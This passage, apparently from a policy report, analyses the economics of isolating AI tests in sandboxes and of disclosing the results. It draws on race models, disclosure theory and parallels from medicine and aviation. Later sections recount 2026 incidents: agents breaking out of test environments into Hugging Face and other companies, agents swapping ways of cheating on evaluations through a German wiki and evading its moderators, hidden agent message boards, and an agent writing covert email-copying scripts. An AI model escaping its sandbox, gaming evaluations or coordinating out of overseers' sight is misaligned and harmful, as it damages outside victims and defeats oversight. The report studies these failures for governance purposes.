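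Such a site might have eight servers at $400,000 each, which comes to $800,000 a year if they last four years. Ten staff at $500,000 each would add $5 million a year, and secure rooms, power and equipment for moving files perhaps another $1 million. The total is about $7 million a year, most of it for staff. These are guesses, but even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be less than half the cost of the week's delay estimated above.

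### What small testers can afford

Only some of these costs grow with the size of the developer. Monitoring at 20 per cent is a similar burden for everyone. An attack exercise costs much the same whoever runs it, so $3 million would be a negligible expense for OpenAI but 15 per cent of a $20 million computing budget. A small developer can reasonably run a smaller exercise if its models are also weaker. The hard case is a small company with a very capable model, perhaps one adapted from another developer's published weights.

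Academics who study models with published weights can run them on their own server and disconnect it from the internet, without asking a developer for access. UK AISI offers Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit for free. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran five sandbox products on a single physical server, so strong isolation does not require a data centre.

Choosing and maintaining the software takes skill, though, and a small team can't rely on the type of sandbox alone. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked 14 features of the operating system's kernel that past attacks have exploited, and counted how many a program in each sandbox could reach. The count was 5 for gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host, and 11 for Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. Arrakis had a count of 12, even though it uses small virtual machines, generally the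 stronger design. Reaching a feature is not the same as exploiting it, and the count was one of six measures, which the researchers chose not to add up.

They also found that some products pass on security fixes immediately while others lag by more than 471 days. This affects how much small testers gain from large developers' spending. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI contributed fixes to several free projects, including gVisor and the Linux kernel, after its attack exercises. Anyone who uses that software gets part of the benefit of a multimillion-dollar exercise for free, but only once the fixes reach the version they run, which someone on the team has to check.

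For outside testers of commercial models, isolation may not be the main expense. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the computing for larger tests is becoming prohibitively expensive, and that testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. Some testers who used to get weeks with a model before its release now get days. A tester who spends one of three days building a sandbox loses a third of the testing time, so a toolkit that works straight away is worth more than its price suggests. More money for sandboxes would not lengthen testing windows or widen access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that windows are short and access is limited because developers grant access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

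Realistic test material can also cost more than the isolation around it. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder hacking test based on serious unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and told him that its model could simply use the open internet to find new flaws. That would be cheaper for the developer because the risk would fall on whoever owned the software.

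Sharing a facility could help with the large fixed costs. If ten universities and institutes split the $7 million annual cost of the test site, each would pay $700,000 a year. A government institute and a few large research groups could afford that, though most academics could not. The members would probably have to queue, and a flaw in the site would affect all ten, as Irregular's mistake affected several developers. They would also have to persuade developers to hand over their weights before testing commercial models there. A site run by a government institute seems most likely to succeed at that, but a university consortium wouldn't need anyone's permission to start testing models with published weights.

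## Economic theory of testing and disclosure, and its tests in other industries

Economic theory suggests three reasons why a developer that can easily afford to test its AI systems in isolation may still choose not to. Most of the harm from a failure may fall on other people, a rival may pull ahead while the developer tests, or the test may reveal something the developer would have to publish. Researchers have checked parts of these arguments in industries with much longer records than AI.

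### When other people bear the loss

In an invented example of an externality, isolating a test costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. An incident would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $2 billion.

Developer's gain: 4% × $200 million = $8 million

Joint gain: 4% × $2,200 million = $88 million

The developer declines because isolation would cost it $20 million and save it only $8 million. It would decline even perfect isolation at that price, since removing the whole 5 per cent chance would save it only $10 million. For society as a whole, isolation would be worth the money even if it cut the chance by just one percentage point.

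The developer breaks even when an incident would cost it $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion harm, so a further $300 million in fines, damages or lost customers is enough to change its mind. But if only half of incidents come to light, the developer pays this extra sum half as often, so the sum has to be $600 million. If one in ten comes to light, it has to be $3 billion, which is more than the harm. Finding incidents therefore matters as much as punishing them. Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in.

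The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system during a test, the harm can be all three, because the victim may never notice the break-in and has no particular reason to suspect an AI company.

The example assumes that the developer knows the chances, which in practice nobody does. It may also understate what a large developer could lose. If an incident took half a per cent off the value of a $200 billion company, the company would lose $1 billion, which on the example's figures is more than enough to make it pay for isolation. Whether incidents really cost developers that much depends on how much attention they get and how markets react, which can't be worked out from theory.

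#### Two liability rules

Courts can shift the loss onto the developer in two main ways. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court treats isolation as reasonable care, the developer's expected costs in the invented example are as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | If it isolates | If it does not |
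|---|---|---|
| No liability | 22 | 10 |
| Strict liability | 42 | 110 |
| Negligence | 22 | 110 |

Either rule is enough to make the developer isolate its tests. A negligence rule costs the developer less, because outsiders still bear the remaining 1 per cent risk. It also requires a court to decide what reasonable care is. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reason that firms under a negligence rule will take proper care and so never have to pay. That may be true of a bicycle factory, but good practice for sandboxes changed several times in 2026 alone, so a developer could easily misjudge what a court would expect.

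Both rules fail if too few victims can identify who harmed them. If only one incident in ten comes to light, the developer goes back to skipping isolation under either rule. Strict liability also fails against small companies. A start-up can't lose more than it is worth, so a $20 million precaution isn't worthwhile for one worth less than $500 million. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would charge more for a badly isolated test. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still lists insurance coverage for AI risks among the matters governments need to clarify.

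### Racing

Competition adds another cost. In a second invented example, the developer has one equal rival, and whichever releases its model first earns an extra $400 million. If both isolate their tests, or neither does, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one isolates its tests, the delay reduces its chance to 40 per cent.

With a rival, a developer that skips isolation gains $40 million from the race and saves $20 million. An incident would have to cost it $1.5 billion before isolation paid, three times as much as without the rival. Both developers reason the same way, so both skip isolation and neither gets ahead. A rule that made both isolate would cost each only the $20 million.

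#### "Racing to the precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

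Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and on those occasions it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Teams choose less safety when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when capability matters less relative to risk-taking. Every team chooses complete safety if the relative importance of capability (μ) is at least as large as the level of enmity between teams (e) times the number of teams (n).

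Teams that know their own capability, but not their rivals', take risks only when they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the top team bases its safety level only on its lead over the second team. It sets that level at the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, because the second team would find it too dangerous to undercut it any further. The table shows the probability of disaster in some invented settings, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

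| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the outcome is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners. Once teams know their own capability, publishing every team's capability usually increases the danger. The exception is the third row, where enmity is moderate and taking risks matters a lot, because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

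Adding teams normally raises the danger too. More teams can slightly lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to have low capability.

This complicates the case for developers publishing their capability evaluations. Published results let rivals see how far ahead or behind they are, and that information raises the danger in most of the table's cases. However, the model applies only loosely to isolated testing. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and only once its AI is finished, whereas a sandbox can fail at a developer that never wins.

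#### What changes the result about information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and each state's chance of winning depends on the gap between their scores and on m, which measures how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by half a point wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and over 99 per cent of the time when m is 10.

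Public information then leads states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if it shows they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They also model a race in which the loser affects the risk, which is closer to the situation in testing. That race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the influence on safety grows.

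*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a race in which falling behind doesn't have to lead to recklessness. A state that is behind waits to deploy a risky technology until it catches up, provided that its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is fairly weak. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, but it makes two common simplifying assumptions, that there are only two identical players and that they learn about safety at a fixed rate instead of choosing how much to spend on it. A model with the second assumption can't explain much about why a developer would or wouldn't buy a sandbox.

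*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), models two firms that watch each other and can each stop developing for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race will not go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms learn of a stop slowly enough, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain.

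The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. When each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either race or stop, and faster monitoring can discourage stopping because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Even faster monitoring solves this problem, because the rival can then respond almost at once.

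In a later model, from September, firms can also pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady speed and that disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research. The firms race when risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so the same two firms might end up in a safe industry or a dangerous one.

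Firms will sometimes accept a high risk of disaster. In an invented example, suppose that racing raises both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. Starting from the point where capability and safety are level, the firms do better by pacing together only if the risk of disaster from racing is more than about 10 per cent a year. This calculation includes only the firms' lost profits, so outsiders would want them to slow down much sooner.

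Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms hide their internal capabilities for a while. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Publishing internal test results would shorten that period and make the race safer, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. The results probably differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't react to what they learn. Real developers release several AI models a year and follow each other closely, so the newer economic models seem more realistic on this point.

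#### How much of the problem is the race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers while AI increasingly automates its own development. Each company wants to arrive first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The paper tries to separate the effect of this race from the effect of the externality. In the main scenario, racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the same research share for all three, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

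Removing the race for the prize first closes over 90 per cent of the gap between those two risks, but this share depends on the order of removal. When Gan averages over both orders, the race accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent in a scenario that starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

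These figures are illustrative, and the 18 months and 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chooses the size of the prize and assumes that racing companies put half their computing into research, then calculates how much arriving early must affect who wins the prize to explain that share. Because the calculation assumes that companies race, it can't show that they do. When the starting chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no effect of arriving early, of any size, can explain the assumed share of computing.

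Requiring more safety work has a modest effect in this model. If every company raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Audits don't slow the race either, because a company that passes them gains as much from speed as before. A duty to isolate tests would protect outsiders during the tests, but it would also do little to slow development, because it would add only a few weeks.

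Gan also finds that if every company published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Publishing test scores is different because it shows rivals how far ahead a company is without helping them catch up. Gan acknowledges that disclosures are late and incomplete in practice, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

#### An experiment with people

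Since the models disagree, evidence of how people behave in a race would help. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development each round. The game resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and costs more. Each unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also increased that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

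The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction was correct. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was weak and disappeared in one version of the analysis.

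The finding about opponents fits the race models well. But Fernández Domingos and Han found it only after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the finding. The risk also fell entirely on the player who took it, so the experiment didn't test how people treat risks to strangers, which is the main issue when a sandbox leaks.

### Why silence can count as bad news

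A developer that has tested its model must decide whether to publish the results. According to an old argument in economics, it will publish them voluntarily.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because he would have said seven if it held seven. If he says nothing, they assume it is empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to state the true number. Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

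If what economists call unravelling applied to AI, people would assume that a developer that kept quiet about a test had the worst possible result. Every developer with a better result would then publish it, and the only law needed would be one against lying.

Unravelling requires strong conditions, including that buyers can easily check a claim, as they can by counting apples. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which no patient can verify. A developer's claim that it isolated a test properly is closer to the doctor's. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can't judge such claims from public information, and want independent auditors to examine confidential material. They propose four levels of assurance, the top two of which are not yet feasible.

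Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when buyers can't be sure of this, sellers with bad news can hide it by staying silent. Buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who never looked, so they assume something between bad news and no news. Polinsky and Shavell give the same reason why unravelling stops in their model. This explanation fits AI testing well, because in August 2026 nobody outside a developer could tell whether its silence about break-ins meant that it had searched its logs and found some, or that it hadn't searched.

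Withholding information hurts a developer only if the people who would penalise it care about the subject. Buyers care whether a model is safe for them to use. They may care much less whether it broke into someone else's server during testing, and a high score on a hacking test may attract customers who want a security tool. Unravelling might therefore lead developers to disclose how safe their products are but not how well they isolate their tests.

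### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

The obvious remedy for silence is to make publication compulsory. But a developer that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look.

In a third invented example, buyers pay 10 for a product they know is safe, 2 for one they know is unsafe, and 6 if nobody knows whether it is safe. Half of all products are safe, and a test costs 0.5. The seller's average return depends on the rule and on what buyers believe.

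| Rule | If the seller tests | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It must publish every result | 5.5 | 6 |
| Publication is voluntary, and buyers think nobody tests | 7.5 | 6 |
| Publication is voluntary, and buyers think everybody tests | 5.5 | 2 |

If sellers must publish any test results, buyers know that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay 6. A seller who tests would receive 10 or 2 with equal probability, which also averages 6, but the test costs 0.5, so no seller tests.

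If publication is voluntary and buyers can't see who has tested, a seller can publish good results and hide bad ones. Testing is then profitable whatever buyers believe, so every seller tests. Buyers realize this and assume that a seller who publishes nothing got a bad result. Sellers end up with 5.5 each, less than the 6 they would have had if nobody tested, but a seller who was the only one not to test would do even worse.

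To add Dye's point to the example, suppose that a fifth of sellers cannot test. A silent seller is then twice as likely to be hiding a bad result as to have no result, and buyers pay 3.33 for a silent seller's product. Because buyers can't tell the two groups apart, sellers with bad results gain and those who couldn't test lose.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, proved a general version of this paradox, in which sellers test and disclose unless disclosure is compulsory. Whether less testing is bad depends on whether the information from a test creates value or is mere foreknowledge, a distinction Shavell (1994) draws in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. In the example, the tests mostly move money between safe and unsafe sellers, so the cost of testing is largely wasted. Shavell concludes that sellers test too much when disclosure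 is voluntary, and that it is desirable to require them to disclose.

Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, but firms learn more when they are free to stay silent. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that a duty to disclose loses some of its advantage when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, as AI developers surely do. Tests for dangerous capabilities fall mostly into Shavell's valuable category because people who defend computer networks can act on the results, so discouraging these tests would be a real loss.

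The solution is to require the test as well as the publication. Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to publish would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. In practice, regulators know too little to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier rider. A law that required "a hacking test" would leave a developer free to choose an easy test or give the agent too little time to succeed.

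According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018), sellers who design their own tests have a reason to keep them crude and tend to choose simple pass/fail tests, but a planner can improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A developer's statement that its model stayed below a danger threshold is a pass/fail result, and it leaves out how close the model came to the threshold and how hard the testers tried.

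Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller may disclose less often when damages for withholding information rise or when it is more likely to get caught. Presumably, buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's product, which makes silence more profitable. This effect shouldn't carry over to isolation failures, whose victims haven't bought anything. Similarly, under strict liability, buyers who receive full compensation don't need to know the risk, but strangers affected by a break-in still want to know about it so they can at least change their passwords.

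More competition doesn't necessarily lead to more disclosure. In *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, Levin, Peck and Ye (2005) predict more disclosure from a monopoly than from two competing firms when disclosing costs money.

### Warnings and grades

Other industries have had compulsory disclosure for decades, and researchers have measured some of its effects. Data breaches are probably the closest parallel to isolation failures, because in both cases a company loses control of something, other people are harmed, and the company is often the first to find out.

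In 2003 California began to require companies to notify people whose data had leaked, and other American states passed similar laws in different years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these differences in timing to compare changes in states with and without a law. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

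A cut of 6.1 per cent is small. In the externality example, it would lower the chance of an incident from 5 to 4.7 per cent. The true effect on breaches might be larger, since people who receive a warning may become more likely to notice identity theft and complain about it. Or it might be smaller, because some of the benefit came from victims who protected themselves after the warning. That benefit would carry over to AI, as an organisation that hears of a break-in can change its passwords. But a duty to report only known failures gives a company no reason to search its logs for others, and may discourage it from searching.

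Restaurant grades are based on test results rather than accidents. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade from their hygiene inspections to display in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared hospital admissions there with those in the rest of California and found that admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. Inspection scores also rose, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. For years this was a standard example of disclosure making people safer.

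In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the question with better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness then fell across the region, including in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Their checks did not support the 20 per cent fall attributed to the grades. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but the original study no longer provides good evidence that grades kept people out of hospital.

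Even if restaurant grades had worked, AI testing lacks most of the conditions they would have depended on. A public inspector grades every restaurant on one scale, so a restaurant can't avoid a bad grade by skipping the test, whereas an AI developer chooses many of its own tests. The customers who read a restaurant's grade are also the people who would fall ill. But an AI model can harm people who don't use it, such as the owner of a server on the other side of the world, who can't protect himself by choosing a different model.

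### Missing results in medicine

Like AI developers, drug companies pay for trials of their own products, see the results first, and have a lot of money at stake.

Erick Turner and colleagues showed how companies use this freedom in a 2008 study of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, all registered by companies with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They compared the FDA's files with the medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published with their disappointing results plainly stated. The published results made the drugs seem 32 per cent more effective than the full set did.

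Doctors couldn't treat the missing trials as bad news, as unravelling would require, because they mostly didn't know the trials existed. Turner and colleagues could count them only because the FDA had a complete list. No equivalent list exists for AI tests, so nobody can say what share of bad results developers leave out.

Registering trials in advance seems to help. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began to declare their main outcome publicly beforehand, 17 (57 per cent) found a benefit. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because other things also changed over those decades, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat. A register that listed each AI test before it started would cost little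 compared with the tests themselves.

A legal duty to report has worked less well. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of them, and for 64 per cent when late postings were included. The law allowed fines of over $10,000 a day, but the FDA hadn't imposed any. Companies did better than universities, perhaps because they had staff whose job was to comply. Large AI developers could presumably meet a reporting duty too, if somebody checked that they did.

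The studies of medicine don't settle whether a duty to publish discourages testing. A drug company can't sell a new drug without trials, so it can't respond to the duty by giving them up. AI developers have more freedom to forgo testing, so the evidence from medicine understates the risk that a duty to publish would lead them to test less.

### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

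The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the regulator, which could suspend their licences. NASA staff remove the names before sharing the lessons. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

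It is hard to say how many lives this reporting system has saved. It covers the whole country, so there is no comparison group, and flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary.

Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) tested whether airlines learn from near misses. They followed US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline's accident record with its own earlier experience. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. OpenAI's staff similarly failed to recognise a threat in May 2026 when they saw agents leaving each other notes.

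The TWA crash is a close parallel. Several developers used test environments from Irregular, and each could have learned from an open connection that another had found. A confidential system would suit this kind of problem because a developer could warn its rivals without embarrassing itself. It would also avoid the perverse incentive in the third invented example, because a bad result would no longer lower the price.

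But a pilot who reports a mistake was usually on the plane and so has a strong reason to want the problem fixed, while a developer is not in danger when its agent breaks into someone else's computer. Confidential reporting would not change the developer's share of the loss, so the developer in the first example would still save only $8 million by isolating its tests. The aviation system also excludes accidents and crimes, and an agent's break-in at a real company could count as either. A similar system for AI would probably be most useful when an agent found a way out of its test environment and nobody got hurt.

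## The public record: attention and the disclosure of results

Publicity after an isolation failure might lead developers to test more carefully or publish more of what they find, or it might only improve their explanations. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence, but they involve only four developers, who wrote most of the accounts themselves.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, but it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public the next day.

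| Incident | Developer knew | Affected parties told | Public learned | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July, with warning signs from May | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim's own notice, then OpenAI's investigation |
| Anthropic, three incidents | 24 July | 27 July, though only two of the three had responded by 30 July | 30 July | A search begun on 23 July, after OpenAI's post |
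| Meta, test by Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear, but it came six days after Anthropic's disclosure |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | 29 July | Unclear | By mid-September | A warning from Irregular |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Unclear, but weeks earlier according to staff | Unclear | Early September | A Reuters report |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | August | Date unclear | September | Preparation for an outside review |
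| Google, tests by Irregular | Late July | Date unclear | 18 September | Questions from The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | September | An announcement by the prime minister |

The wiki in the table is DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming site that anyone can edit. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents used it for about two months to swap ways of cheating on their evaluation tasks. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

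The Australian case may not belong with the rest, because it is unclear whether the agent that got into the Medicare portal was being tested, in training or doing other work. Without knowing that, nobody can confidently call it an isolation failure.

OpenAI took a day to publish after connecting its agents to Hugging Face, Anthropic took six days after finding its first three incidents, and Google took about seven weeks. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google chose not to publish because no damage had occurred, and compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers find and report security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities.

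OpenAI deserves less credit for its speed than the dates alone would imply, because Hugging Face or the police would probably have traced the attack to it before long. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence when the two companies compared notes on 20 July. Anthropic had more choice, since the two victims it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. It could have told the victims privately without publishing anything.

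### Attention or information?

Anthropic's search is the best evidence that one developer's disclosure makes another more careful. Anthropic says it began looking because of OpenAI's announcement, and on 23 July it knew of no incident of its own that could have prompted the search. Within a week, the search had both exposed a connection that had been open for months and led Irregular to warn OpenAI.

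OpenAI's post attracted attention, but other developers also learned from it that an agent might have reached the internet from a test they believed was sealed. A private warning could have given them the same information. Google received a private warning from Irregular and told the victims and the authorities, but said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked. This is a single case, but it suggests that information can be enough to get a developer to warn victims, while publication may take outside pressure.

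OpenAI made some of its changes before there was any publicity about its role, so that publicity can't explain them. On 20 July, the day before its post, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound access for the affected research workloads and required them all to use small virtual machines. What the agents had done to OpenAI's own systems was reason enough for these changes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

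The cause of the August pause in training is harder to identify. The company had faced public criticism for weeks by then, but its engineers would have needed time to harden its research environments even without it.

OpenAI faced legal exposure almost from the start. It brought in outside lawyers, and the security firm CrowdStrike worked partly to assist them. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general sent the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks" before July. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in the week of the technical report, and others had already asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

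OpenAI had promised to publish more by 29 July, so the letter was not the reason for the promise. The letter may still have affected what went into the report. A company that has to preserve its records has less to gain from leaving out something the records would reveal, although its lawyers will also want to admit as little as possible.

People also credit publicity for things that were already under way. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that two members of Congress cited the attack when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but that their draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of the intrusion.

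### How OpenAI's account grew

OpenAI (2026) first described the incident in its post of 21 July. The post called the test environment "highly isolated" and said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention that staff had seen agents using a message board in May, or that responders had let a suspicious run continue in June.

A week later, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a much longer account of 23 pages, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post. OpenAI disclosed in them that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. It did not name the services. Modal, a cloud computing company, said in a statement carried by Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its platform had not been compromised and that a customer had left an opening in its own sandboxes.

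OpenAI described the message board in August at Black Hat, a security conference. By 10 August, The Spokesman-Review's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) had reported that staff failed to notice it for weeks. The technical report of 26 August gave the dates of the missed warnings.

The later additions show that outsiders who read only the July post would have had far too favourable a picture of OpenAI's monitoring. They don't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything in July, since an account written a day after discovery is bound to be incomplete, and the people who wrote it may not have known what another team had seen in May.

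The wiki case is more damaging. Employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the employees had accused executives. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. If the employees are right, OpenAI did not disclose a similar incident during the weeks when its conduct was attracting the most attention.

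The exposure apparently changed what OpenAI publishes. When the company confirmed its role, it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In November OpenAI disclosed the agent that had written scripts for secretly copying email but never run them. Outsiders were unlikely to discover this, so OpenAI could easily have kept it secret.

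But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides which cases it covers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that expanding the current laws would be a more durable solution.

### The terms of outside reviews

Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their incidents by inviting outside investigators, on very different terms.

METR and Redwood Research examined roughly the week around the Hugging Face attack. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms and that the investigators had only a few days at its offices. According to Nolan, the review also left out the separate takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued after the period they examined. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after the wreckage had been destroyed. David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Mila blamed the arrangement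 more than the investigators, because groups like METR need to stay on good terms with developers to keep their access.

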